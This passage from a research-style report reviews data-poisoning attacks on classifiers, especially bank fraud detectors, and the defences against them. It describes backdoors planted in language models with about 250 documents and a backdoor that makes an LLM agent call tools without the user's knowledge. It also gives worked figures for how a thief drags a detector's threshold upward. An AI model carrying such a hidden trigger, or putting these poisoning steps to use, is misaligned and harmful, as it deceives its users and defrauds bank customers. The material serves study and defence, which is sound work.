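The best evidence comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text, each designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

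When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned trained models on data that included poisoned examples, the attack's success depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Further training on clean data alone slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

An attacker could probably get this many documents into a model's training data, because much of it comes from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training dataset. This share is more than a thousand times what sufficed for the largest model. Banks don't collect payment records from the web, so this route matters more for malware, spam and phishing detectors that learn from public collections.

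Some attacks need more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a backdoor that made a language-model agent use a tool without the user's knowledge. No attempt succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share of the data, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

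There doesn't seem to be a comparable test on ordinary classifiers. Most experiments keep the size of the training set fixed, so the number and the share of poisoned records rise together. This was the case in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025). Raising the poisoned share from 0.5% to 10% increased a backdoor's success from nothing to 60% on hate speech, while 1% or 2% was enough for near-certain success on film reviews. The share an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the task, but these results don't show whether a larger set of clean reviews would have protected the classifier.

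Theory gives some reason to expect the answer to differ between attacks. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to make an accurate prediction, no defence can tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*. If *n* is 100, the limit is around 100 poisoned examples in 10,000 and around 10,000 in a million. With a good enough defence, a larger dataset could then tolerate proportionally more poisoned examples.

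Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that, under certain conditions, a single poisoned record can plant a backdoor in a linear model or a common type of neural network. The attacker doesn't need to see the training data but must know general facts such as its size and the range of its values. In the general case for linear models, the poisoned record has to become more extreme as the amount of clean data grows. This should make it easier to spot, though Peinemann and colleagues didn't study whether a defender would notice it.

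The exception is a feature that never appears in genuine records, as with the beekeeping loans. No genuine record counteracts the trigger, so the poisoned record doesn't have to be more extreme when there is more clean data. A linear model's decisions on ordinary cases also don't change at all. Flipped labels, by contrast, have to outweigh the correctly labelled records around them, and a larger dataset usually contains more of those.

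If this reasoning holds for fraud detectors, a large bank is better protected than a small one against scattered wrong labels, including undisputed frauds labeled as legitimate, but no better protected against a backdoor. Researchers could test this fairly simply by poisoning payment datasets of several sizes, first with the same number of records and then with the same share, and comparing the results.

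## Poisoning a fraud detector through its own retraining

A fraudster can put a wrong label into a bank's training data by committing a fraud that nobody notices. The bank approves the payment, the customer never disputes it, and the bank trains the next version of its detector on it as a genuine payment. The fraudster doesn't have to break into the bank's database or bribe its staff. Paladini and colleagues assume that the bank assigns every label itself, and their attack works because the bank gets some of them wrong.

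A successful evasion attack therefore becomes a poisoning attack when the bank retrains, whether or not the fraudster intends it. A deliberate poisoner waits for the update and then tries a payment that the old detector would have blocked. Ventura's 2021–22 Milan thesis, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, describes how such frauds can look like a change in the customer's spending habits, which is partly what banks retrain to keep up with.

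A dispute corrects the label, but it may come late. If a bank retrains every week and the customer complains after five weeks, about five versions of the detector have already learned from the mistake. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) adds that the bank would have to use the same labels to check its model for damage. A test on recent payments would count each unnoticed fraud as a genuine payment that the detector correctly accepted.

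### Ten payments of €210

Suppose a detector uses only the payment amount. It sets its threshold midway between the average genuine payment, €40, and the average fraud, €400, so it blocks anything above €220. A thief makes ten payments of €210, which all pass, and nobody complains.

At the next retraining, the average fraud is still €400, because the bank hasn't recorded any new frauds. The average genuine payment goes up, but by less if there are more earlier payments. With 100 earlier payments, the new average is (100 × 40 + 10 × 210) / 110, or about €55.

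| Genuine payments behind the average | New average | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | €40.00 | €220.00 |
| 100 | €55.45 | €227.73 |
| 10 | €125.00 | €262.50 |

Ten payments hardly affect an average across all of a bank's customers, but they can transform one customer's profile. Individual profiles are useful because a payment that is normal for one person may be very odd for another. However, they are built from short records, which a thief can quickly fill with fraudulent payments. New customers and people who rarely use their accounts are the most exposed.

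The thief can then repeat the attack at a higher amount. Starting from the €262.50 threshold in the last row, ten payments of €260 would raise it to €285, and ten more of €280 would raise it to about €299. Each round raises the threshold by less because the profile keeps growing. But if the profile covered only the latest ten payments, the first round would replace all the genuine ones and raise the threshold to €305. A second round, at €300, would raise it to €350.

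*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyzes a similar detector, which raises an alarm when a new data point lies more than a fixed distance from the average of past data. The attacker's best move is to place each point just within that distance, in the direction of the attack they want to make later. Nelson and Joseph had already shown that if the detector keeps all past points, the number of poisoned points needed grows exponentially with how far the attacker wants to drag the average. Kloft and Laskov showed that it grows only linearly if the detector keeps a fixed number of points. Starting from 100 points, dragging the average by five times the alarm distance takes nearly 15,000 poisoned points if the detector keeps them all, but 500 if each new point replaces an average one.

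A bank can't keep all past payments in the average, because its detector would then adapt very slowly when customers really changed their habits. But genuine data also pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov proved a strict limit on how far the average can move if the attacker supplies only a limited share of the data. At a share of 20%, the attacker's data and the genuine data balance once the average has moved about a quarter of the alarm distance. A thief is unlikely to supply 20% of a bank's payments, but could supply half of one customer's with only ten payments in the example above.

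### Thirty victims and eight weeks

Paladini and colleagues describe their 2023 study as the first on poisoning in fraud detection. They used 475,767 transfers that 58,508 customers of an Italian bank made between October 2014 and February 2015. About 1% were frauds, nearly all synthetic. The study tested six detectors: logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM), a random forest, a neural network, XGBoost and an active-learning system that combined the random forest with a second model. Each was a single model for all customers, retrained every week or every two weeks, with more weight on recent transfers.

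The simulated thief chooses 30 customers and reads their past transfers. For each customer, the thief plans transfers with plausible times and amounts and tests them on a surrogate model trained on the same bank's records from 2012 and 2013. If the surrogate rejects a transfer, the thief lowers the amount and tries again until the surrogate accepts it or the transfer is no longer worth making. The thief then submits the accepted transfers to the bank. If the detector flags any of them, the bank freezes the account and the thief can't steal from that customer again. Otherwise, the thief waits for the bank to retrain the detector and then submits more transfers.

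The thief follows one of three strategies. The conservative one aims to raise the amount by 75% per round, the medium one by 125% and the greedy one by 175%, with the increases capped at €2,500, €4,000 and €5,000 respectively. The more cautious strategies partly make up for their smaller increases by adding transfers faster.

The table averages the results over the three strategies, with retraining every two weeks.

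| Detector | Victims protected, black-box | Stolen, black-box | Stolen, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 89% | €55,000 | €294,000 |
| Active learning | 85% | €53,000 | €274,000 |
| XGBoost | 71% | €187,000 | €424,000 |
| Logistic regression | 63% | €256,000 | €673,000 |
| SVM | 61% | €291,000 | €920,000 |
| Neural network | 59% | €267,000 | €502,000 |

Across all the tests with limited knowledge, the detectors protected between 53% and 91% of the victims, and the thief stole between about €42,000 and €388,000. Losses occurred even when the detection rate was high, because the bank often froze an account only after several transfers had gone through. The surrogate rejected about nine in ten of the transfers the thief planned. Of those the thief submitted, between 49% and 83% passed.

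A white-box thief tests each planned transfer on an exact copy of the detector, so the bank never catches any that the thief sends. The largest theft, just over €1 million, occurred when the bank used the SVM. The random forest limited the damage even from white-box attacks, because its copy rejected about 98% of the planned transfers, compared with 71% to 82% for the SVM's copy.

Paladini and colleagues consider their detectors a worst case for the attacker because they flag transfers so readily. Each caught more than 90% of ordinary frauds but also flagged between 4% and 9% of genuine transfers. At this bank's volume, that is roughly 120 to 260 false alarms a day, more than many fraud teams could check. A bank that raised its threshold to make the number of alerts manageable would probably let more of the attack through.

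### Training on artificial frauds

The thief can copy a customer's usual amounts and times but has to send the money somewhere new, usually from an unfamiliar connection. The Milan group's countermeasure exploits this. Before each retraining, the bank takes some genuine transfers and changes details such as the payee's account, the country and the internet connection, but keeps the amount and time. In one example, a €3,100 transfer to an Italian account becomes a €3,100 transfer to a Spanish account, made at the same time over another network.

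The bank runs these artificial frauds through a preliminary version of the detector and keeps the ones that version misses. It labels them "fraud", substitutes them for the original transfers in the training data, and trains the final version. This is a form of adversarial training that doesn't need gradients, so it also works for tree-based models.

| Detector | Reduction in theft, black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
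|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99% | 100% | 76% |
| Random forest | 93% | 83% | 70% |
| SVM | 91% | 86% | 73% |
| Logistic regression | 75% | 72% | 56% |
| Neural network | 57% | 65% | 35% |
| Active learning | 6% | 56% | 24% |

These figures are again averages over the three strategies. Paladini and colleagues give a range of 32% to 96% for individual tests with limited knowledge, but this doesn't match their detailed results. The 32% was an increase in theft, for the active-learning system against a conservative thief. In the tests where theft fell, it fell by 13% to 100%.

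False positives rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine transfers would flag about 9% after an 83% rise. For a bank already short of investigators, the extra false positives could cost more than the attack.

The countermeasure mostly stops the attack at the start. With it, the detectors made half of their detections within about two to five days of the attack's start, whereas some had previously taken two weeks. Once a first fraud had passed, the defended detectors were much less reliable at catching later ones. In one test of the SVM, for example, total losses fell by 91%, but the amount stolen in the remaining thefts grew twice as fast from week to week as it had without the countermeasure.

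The test also favoured the defence in two ways. The researchers chose the number of artificial frauds by measuring each detector's errors on transfers from their own white-box attacks, so they tuned the defence on the kind of attack they then tested it against. And both the simulated thief and the artificial frauds use the thief's own connection. A thief with malware on the victim's computer could send the money from that computer, which would remove one of the clues that the defence trains the detector to use.

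### Poisoning or bigger thefts?

When the thief had limited knowledge and faced no countermeasure, the amount stolen grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week. Poisoning could explain this growth, but the thief's strategy is also to steal more in every round. If a detector would have accepted a €1,000 transfer from the beginning and the thief starts at €300, the amount stolen will rise for several rounds even if the detector never changes.

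The researchers report no test of the same thief against a detector that never retrained, which they would have needed to separate the two effects. The study therefore shows that a patient thief can steal a lot of money when the detector retrains, but not how much of that money depends on the retraining.

Some of the results suggest that poisoning the model contributed little to the theft. The amount stolen was usually about the same whether the bank retrained every week or every two weeks. The clearest exception was the neural network against a white-box thief, where weekly retraining raised the total stolen from around €500,000 to between €729,000 and €914,000. Even that increase may have come from the schedule rather than the poisoning, because a thief who waits for each update gets twice as many chances to raise the amount when the bank retrains weekly.

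There were also very few poisoned records. The rates that Paladini and colleagues report for attacks with limited knowledge work out to between 55 and 114 accepted frauds, or 0.01% to 0.02% of all transfers, in data that also contained nearly 5,000 correctly labelled frauds. In the threshold example, such a small share would not visibly change a bank-wide average.

A small share of poisoned records can still be enough if the attacker designs them for one target. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* reports that poisoning 0.06% of a malware detector's training data per target made it misclassify 92% of the chosen files. But the bank thief picks transfers for the money, not for their effect on the model, and can't control most of the transfers' features.

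The thief may have benefited more from changes to the customer's profile than from retraining. The bank's aggregated features include accepted frauds in the customer's history, so a successful theft immediately makes the next one look less unusual, even without retraining. If this accounts for most of the growth, a bank that stopped retraining would lose the ability to learn about new frauds and gain very little protection.

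A better experiment would use three copies of the detector. One would never retrain, one would retrain with the attack's frauds correctly labelled, and one would retrain as the bank normally does. The gap between the last two would measure the effect of the wrong labels.

### What later work in Milan adds

Two theses from the same university extend the attack, but neither fills this gap. Ventura attacked eight detectors through 15 victims each. The surrogate combined several models, and the thief could change more details of a transfer. When the thief had partial knowledge, the detection rate was between 0% and 50%. Ventura also tried raising the amounts, the number of transfers, or both. Raising only the amounts worked well, while adding transfers was harder to hide. The detectors retrained in every case.

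Biarese's 2022–23 thesis, *AdvBench*, compared nine attack methods against five detectors over eight weeks. Its software can simulate evasion without the poisoning phase, which is close to the missing comparison, but the thesis reports only poisoning attacks.

Biarese's results also differ greatly from the 2023 paper's. One of the nine methods came from Monti, a co-author of that paper. Using the greedy strategy with no knowledge of the detector, it stole about €3.8 million from the random forest, compared with €65,000 in the paper. It stole less from the neural network than in the paper, €159,000 compared with €273,000, and the neural network went from one of the weakest detectors to the strongest. The two setups differ, so the totals may not be comparable. Still, neither study justifies choosing a random forest over a neural network for a bank's fraud detector.

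The thesis does show how much the surrogate matters. When they lacked full knowledge, four of the methods used a neural network as their surrogate, which rejected far more transfers than the XGBoost surrogate the other five used. Those four usually stole less, but more of the transfers they submitted got through. With a stricter surrogate, a thief takes less money but can keep stealing from the same victim for longer.

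No later study, from 2024 to 2026, seems to have used bank data to measure how much a thief gains from retraining alone.

### Victims who never complain

The attack depends on two strong assumptions about the victims. The first is that the thief can read their transfers and make new ones for up to two months. Even the "black-box" thief needs this access. Paladini and colleagues suggest that banking malware makes it possible, which is plausible for some victims.

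Second, victims in the simulation never complain, and the bank protects a customer only if the detector flags a transfer. Paladini and colleagues call this realistic because bank staff normally review only flagged transfers, but customers have their own reasons to check their accounts.

In the greedy attack on the SVM, carried out without inside knowledge, the bank never protected 13 of the 30 victims. If those 13 bore the whole loss of about €350,000, they lost an average of €27,000 each. Some people would notice a loss that size within days. If each victim had a 20% chance per week of noticing, for example, only 17% would still be unaware after eight weeks.

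Ventura notes that malware can alter the web pages a victim sees, so a stolen transfer might not appear on the screen. A declined card, a paper statement or a balance checked on another device would be harder to hide.

A complaint from one customer can also help protect other accounts. The bank can go back and label all the thefts from that customer as fraud, so the next version of the detector learns from correct examples of the attack.

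The assumption that nobody will complain fits some other crimes better. Small fraudulent charges may go unnoticed for months, and money laundering rarely has a victim to report it. Slow poisoning seems better suited to these crimes than to the theft of thousands of euros from people who check their bank balances.

### False votes and borrowed verdicts

Documented attempts to poison a classifier through its own feedback come mainly from email. Webmail users label messages by pressing "spam" or "not spam", so a spammer with enough accounts directly controls some of the labels. A card thief can't label transactions this way and has to rely on customers not reporting fraudulent charges, which are then labelled legitimate.

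Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers were using bots to control hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. Because of these false votes, the filter took longer to block the spammers' computers. The researchers' method for finding groups of such accounts detected 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

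Gmail later faced similar attacks. According to Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein calls this model skewing but doesn't say how far any attempt shifted the filter, so these attempts show only that real attackers try to poison classifiers.

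On its research site Securelist, the security firm Kaspersky cites the Gmail case in explaining the risks to a spam model, DeepQuarantine. Kaspersky considers poisoning far more dangerous to that model than evasion, because the model is one part of a larger system and outsiders can't query it directly. This limited access makes evasion harder, but it doesn't prevent poisoning if outsiders still supply the training data.

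Attackers also use feedback against legitimate content. Bursztein describes a black-market post about using Google to harm a competitor, and a group of 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. The ratings were an attack on a ranking, so they aren't evidence that anyone poisoned a classifier. For a bank, the equivalent would be false disputes. If enough customers claimed that their genuine purchases from one shop were fraudulent, a retrained detector might start to block other customers' purchases there.

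In industrial control systems, a detector may learn only from sensor readings that raised no alarm. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) studies an attacker who poisons such a detector so that a particular later attack goes unnoticed. The detector predicts each reading and raises an alarm only if every real reading in a short period is too far from its prediction. Leaving out data that raised an alarm makes poisoning harder, because the poisoned readings must not raise an alarm either and the attacker can change them only gradually. But anything the detector misses still goes into its training data, as at the bank.

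Malware detectors can learn the mistakes of the antivirus products that label their training data. The attack in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* finds and changes the few bytes in a file that most affect the antivirus verdict. This flips the verdict but barely changes the features the detector learns from, so the detector learns to mislabel files that resemble the original. The poisoned models still performed about as well as before on ordinary files.

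## Defences against poisoning

Adding artificial frauds, as the Milan group did, protects a detector during training. A bank can also act before training, by controlling which records and labels enter the training data, or afterwards, by testing each new version and undoing any damage.

### Where a record came from

Provenance is a record's history: who supplied it, who labelled it, and whether anyone has changed it since. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues recommend provenance checks and ordinary access controls against targeted poisoning, which they consider notoriously hard to stop. If a lender logs every change to a label, an employee who turns 15 defaults into repaid loans leaves evidence. But provenance checks don't catch unnoticed fraud, because the record genuinely came from the bank's own payment system.

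The bank can wait before labelling an undisputed payment legitimate, because the customer may not have checked their account yet. Suppose each victim has a 20% chance per week of noticing the fraud, as in the earlier example. Then 41% of the frauds that got past the detector would still have the wrong label after four weeks, and 7% after twelve.

If the bank trains a model only on payments at least twelve weeks old, the training data contains no newer frauds. The bank could add confirmed frauds at once and hold back only the unconfirmed payments, but then nearly all the recent examples would be frauds. If a popular shop opened last month, the data would include only frauds from that shop, and the model might block its honest customers. Waiting also helps little against money laundering, because complaints about it are rare.

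The bank can also limit how much one account contributes. In the earlier example, ten payments of €210 raised a customer's threshold from €220 to €262.50. If the profile took in only two new payments per update, the threshold would rise to about €234, though it would also adapt more slowly when the customer's habits really changed.

A limit per customer would have done little against the Milan thief, who had only two to four frauds accepted per victim in the attacks with limited knowledge. A limit per receiving account might work better, because the thief has to control the accounts that receive the money. Against the webmail spammers, who may have had over a million hijacked accounts, almost no limit per account would have been low enough.

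### Harmful points and outliers

Data cleaning is used to find poisoned records that still get into the training data. In RONI, one of the oldest methods, the defender trains the model with and without each record and rejects the record if it lowers accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues credit the method to Nelson and colleagues, who had poisoned a spam filter with junk messages full of ordinary words. RONI suits that attack because such messages make the filter noticeably worse. It would miss the beekeeping loans from the earlier backdoor example, which leave every ordinary decision unchanged. It also requires training a new model for every record tested, so a bank could apply it only to batches or samples.

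Outlier removal takes fewer resources. The defender measures how far each record lies from others with the same label and drops the most distant ones. Suppose a customer's payments average €40, with a standard deviation of €30, and the bank drops any payment more than three standard deviations above the average, which is €130. The bank would discard the customer's genuine €600 payment for a washing machine and keep a thief's payments of €120.

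An outlier filter will often miss frauds that are labelled "genuine" in a fraud detector's training data. A fraud enters the data with that label only if the detector accepted it, and detectors tend to accept payments that look ordinary. The detector has therefore already caught most of the frauds that the filter would find.

In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) attacked regression models with poisoned data designed to look ordinary. These models predict a number, such as the interest rate on a Lending Club loan. The attack balances damage to the model against the risk of detection. When the researchers gave most weight to avoiding detection, most of the defences they tried left the model less accurate than it was with no defence.

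One of those defences, TRIM, repeatedly trains a model and keeps the points that the model fits best for the next round of training. This works while the model fits the poisoned points badly. But enough well-hidden poison shifts the model until it fits the poisoned points better than some clean ones, which TRIM then discards. In a simulated example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points when they made up about 24% of the data, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of poisoned points.

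The attack wasn't tailored to any of these defences, so an attacker who knew which one the victim used might do more damage. But hiding the poison weakened the attack, and a bank thief could supply far less than 24% of the data. In the Milan experiments with limited knowledge, the share was at most 0.02%.

Poisoned records can also be detectable because they are too similar to each other. An attack called Beta Poisoning puts wrongly labelled records near the average of another class, where they lie unusually close together. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) built four filters to detect this pattern, and two of them found every poisoned image without a false alarm. But they designed the filters after studying this one attack, and an attacker who spread the records out might get past the filters. In payment data, a filter that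 looks for tight clusters would also flag legitimate monthly subscriptions.

### Twenty-two verified images

A defender can compare new data with a few checked examples instead of guessing what poison looks like. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, October 2026) does this with 22 images: two clean ones from each of ten categories and two confirmed poisons.

SAGE first trains a neural network on a separate image collection, so that images of the same kind get similar lists of numbers. It then measures the similarity *s* between each training image and each of the 22 verified ones, and computes a score:

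score = Σ<sub>poisons</sub> e<sup>τs</sup> / Σ<sub>all 22</sub> e<sup>τs</sup>

The scale τ determines how much the closest matches dominate the score. If τ is 13, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all the clean images scores 0.83. SAGE removes any image that scores at least 0.5. If the similarity to the poisons were only 0.7, the score would be 0.27 and SAGE would keep the image.

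In seven attacks, Han and colleagues poisoned 500 of 50,000 training images, leaving their labels correct. Three of the attacks aimed to get a single image misclassified, and the other four planted backdoors.

| Attack | Success without a defence | Success with SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Three single-image attacks | 15–100% | 0–5% |
| Narcissus backdoor | 91% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets backdoor | 90% | 27% |
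| Wicked-SIG backdoor | 94% | 34% |
| Wicked-Blended backdoor | 94% | 46% |

Against the single-image attacks, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and discarded 1.5% to 2% of the training set. In one test, SAGE and a rival method called EPIC both cut the attack's success rate to 5%, but EPIC discarded 20,174 images, compared with 897 for SAGE. A third method, FLARE, beat SAGE on all four backdoors, but the classifier was then only about 50% accurate.

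The backdoor results are much weaker, and an attacker who succeeds 46% of the time is still a serious problem. Han and colleagues tested SAGE only on images, and not against an attacker who knew about it. They suggest that such an attacker could make the poisons less alike, since SAGE relies on unknown poisons resembling the confirmed ones.

Even two confirmed poisons can be hard to find among images. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this kind. A bank can find them more easily, because every late complaint identifies a fraudulent payment that the bank may already have used in training, labelled as genuine.

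SAGE wrongly discarded about 0.5% to 1% of the clean images. At that rate, a bank with the Milan data would discard roughly 2,600 to 4,800 genuine transfers to remove about a hundred frauds. That may be acceptable, because leaving a payment out of the training data doesn't inconvenience the customer who made it.

### 251 models and a vote

These filters aren't guaranteed to stop a new attack. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides a guarantee that holds whatever the poisoned records contain. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part based only on its contents, so adding poisoned records can't move any other record to a different part.

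Suppose 251 models vote on a payment, 181 for "fraud" and 70 for "genuine". Each record the attacker adds goes into one part of the training data, so it can change at most one vote. Adding 55 records could at worst make the result 126 to 125, which is still "fraud", and reversing it would take at least 56. Changing an existing record can change two votes, because the altered version may land in a different part and affect a second model. The guarantee therefore covers 55 added records or 27 altered ones.

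*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the method also works against backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool a clean model by itself. If a lender used 51 models, the 20 beekeeping loans could be in the training data of at most 20 of them. The other 31, a majority, would have been trained without any such loans.

The method lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed images that the method could withstand on at least half of the test images while still classifying them correctly.

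| Training images | Parts | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Fifty examples are enough for a model to learn to classify digits, but not photographs. When the attacker could change only labels, every model could first be trained on all the photographs without their labels. With the training data split into 1,000 parts, this approach reached 89.0% accuracy, and the models' vote withstood 392 changed labels.

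### Two frauds for each model

Fraud data causes more trouble than photographs, because one class is so rare. The public set of European card payments from September 2013, used in several of the experiments above, has about 490 frauds. This is what happens when a bank splits them:

| Models | Frauds per model | Added records that a unanimous vote withstands |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 45 | 5 |
| 51 | 10 | 25 |
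| 251 | 2 | 125 |

If the records were split randomly among 251 models, about 35 would get no frauds and would presumably classify every payment as genuine. Another 70 or so would get only one. The vote might then be very hard to change, but it would often be wrong. If 181 models classify a fraudulent payment as genuine, the guarantee means only that 55 extra records can't make the bank block it.

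A better way of splitting the data may not help much. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, this method already comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if the models learn from as few examples as possible. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantees by letting the parts overlap, but a bank would still need models that can learn from very few frauds.

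One possible workaround is to give every model all the confirmed frauds and split only the payments labelled "genuine" among the models. The guarantee would then hold against thieves who can add only "genuine" records because their payments go undisputed. It would fail against someone who files false disputes, because each payment falsely labelled as fraud would reach every model.

Other researchers avoid splitting. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates limits on how much poison could affect a model during training. These limits do not understate the effect but can overstate it, so the method may fail to certify a prediction that no attacker could change. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) removes that overstatement for ordinary training procedures, within stated assumptions. Such exact calculations can become very slow as the problem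 grows, so they seem more promising for small models than for a large bank's detector.

### Comparing each version with the last

Before releasing a new version, the bank can run it and the current one on a fixed test set with trusted labels. Using the same records for both makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the new version misses 30 frauds that the current one catches, and catches 10 that the current one misses. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would occur in about two of every thousand comparisons.

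A test set catches attacks that damage the whole model, but it misses a backdoor unless it happens to contain the trigger. Košťál and Jureček's poisoned malware detector would have passed such a test, because it failed only on altered files. The test set therefore needs some altered frauds from past attacks as well as ordinary cases. The bank also has to add new frauds over time and keep the old ones so that versions stay comparable.

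An attack on one group of customers may show up in that group's approval rate. If a lender gets 20,000 applications a week, and approvals in a group of 200 jump from 40% to 75%, the overall approval rate rises by only 0.35 percentage points, so the lender has to check the group's own rate. But if it checks 1,000 groups a week and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about ten false alarms a week. Scoring the same applications with both versions of the model helps, because any difference then comes from the model and not from a change in who applied.

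If something looks wrong with the classifier, the bank can go back to an earlier version. That is quick, but the earlier version was trained on fewer recent frauds, and after eight weeks of slow poisoning, last week's version is probably poisoned too. The bank therefore needs to keep versions from several months back, along with their training data.

### Searching a model for a backdoor

Many defences inspect the finished model, for example by searching for a small pattern that makes the model assign any input to one category. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 backdoor defences and found that only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on one of two small, easy image collections.

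Abad and colleagues then ran representative defences against five existing attacks. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, only one defence, Meta-Sift, stopped the backdoors and kept the classifier accurate. The others either left the backdoor working or made the classifier too inaccurate to use. On a smaller dataset, Meta-Sift stopped the Narcissus backdoor but reduced accuracy to below 10%. Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift differently, and in their tests it found at most 105 of 500 poisons. A bank would struggle to choose a defence from these results because they are inconsistent and most of the evidence is about images.

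A more basic difficulty is that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data without some assumption about the attack, according to a proof by Khaddaj and colleagues cited by Vassilev and colleagues. If the training data shows beekeepers repaying their loans, for example, an attacker may have planted that pattern, or beekeepers may really be good at repaying loans.

### Removing bad data afterwards

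Once the bank finds poisoned records, it can correct or delete them and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining a large neural network takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of chosen records.

Machine unlearning doesn't yet work reliably against poison. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods, using a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training. None consistently matched retraining without the poisoned examples. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images had cut a classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Training it further on the clean images raised accuracy to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining, but the same method usually failed against attacks on chosen cases. Some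 other methods reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves a model further than ordinary examples do, and in directions that clean data doesn't correct. *MUBox* (2025) found that the results of unlearning varied greatly with the type of attack, even when the defender knew which examples were poisoned. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that an attacker can design data to make unlearning slow.

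A defender may find only some of the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that even retraining from scratch then fails, because the remaining poison restores the backdoor. Their unlearning method, designed for this situation, removed more of the poison's effect than an earlier method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

Banks need unlearning less, since boosted trees take fairly little compute to retrain and many banks retrain often anyway. It is harder to find the other frauds by the same thief, perhaps by searching for payments to the same account or from the same device. The bank also has to recalculate its aggregated features, or a deleted theft will still count towards the customer's average spending.

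### Four loan attacks against these defences

The four attacks on a loan model described earlier require different defences. The table is a judgement based on how each defence works, because nobody seems to have tested all the defences on the same lender.

| Attack | Best chance of stopping it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| An employee changes 15 defaults to "repaid" | Access controls and a log of label changes | Outlier removal, because the borrowers' details are genuine |
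| Accomplices take out and repay 60 small loans | A limit on linked borrowers, and a check on the group's approval rate | Label checks, because every label is correct |
| 20 repaid loans for beekeeping equipment create a backdoor | Splitting the data and taking a vote | An ordinary test set, which contains no such loans |
| A few changed labels get one applicant approved | The label log, and hand checks of borderline cases | Approval rates, because only one decision needs to change |

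The 60 repaid loans may be the hardest to deal with, because every record is true, so there is nothing to correct afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues cite Jagielski and colleagues' impossibility result for attacks on a subgroup, which suggests that no general method will solve this. The lender can still make the attack expensive, for instance by giving small loans less weight in training, so that the accomplices must borrow and repay much larger sums.

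## How illicit markets widen the pool of attackers

A defence that relies on making attacks difficult works less well if a specialist can build a tool once and rent it to hundreds of people who couldn't have built it. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Cybercrime Monitor Netherlands 2026* (2026) describes a chain of offenders and criminal services behind almost every cyberattack.

This trade developed partly because early criminal tools were hard to use. As Hughes, Collier and Thomas explain in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), buyers needed help setting up and running the tools, and sellers found they could earn more by selling the two together as a service.

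### Who can afford to attack

In the invented example from earlier, a stolen card costs €20 and an accepted payment brings in €100. A thief who gets 15% of payments through without a tool loses an average of €5 per card. If a tool raises the success rate to 28%, the thief makes an average profit of €8 per card instead. The thief can build this tool for €50,000 or rent it for €500.

| Cards the thief can get | Profit without the tool | Profit after building it | Profit after renting it |
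|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −€250 | −€49,600 | −€100 |
| 500 | −€2,500 | −€46,000 | €3,500 |
| 5,000 | −€25,000 | −€10,000 | €39,500 |
| 10,000 | −€50,000 | €30,000 | €79,500 |

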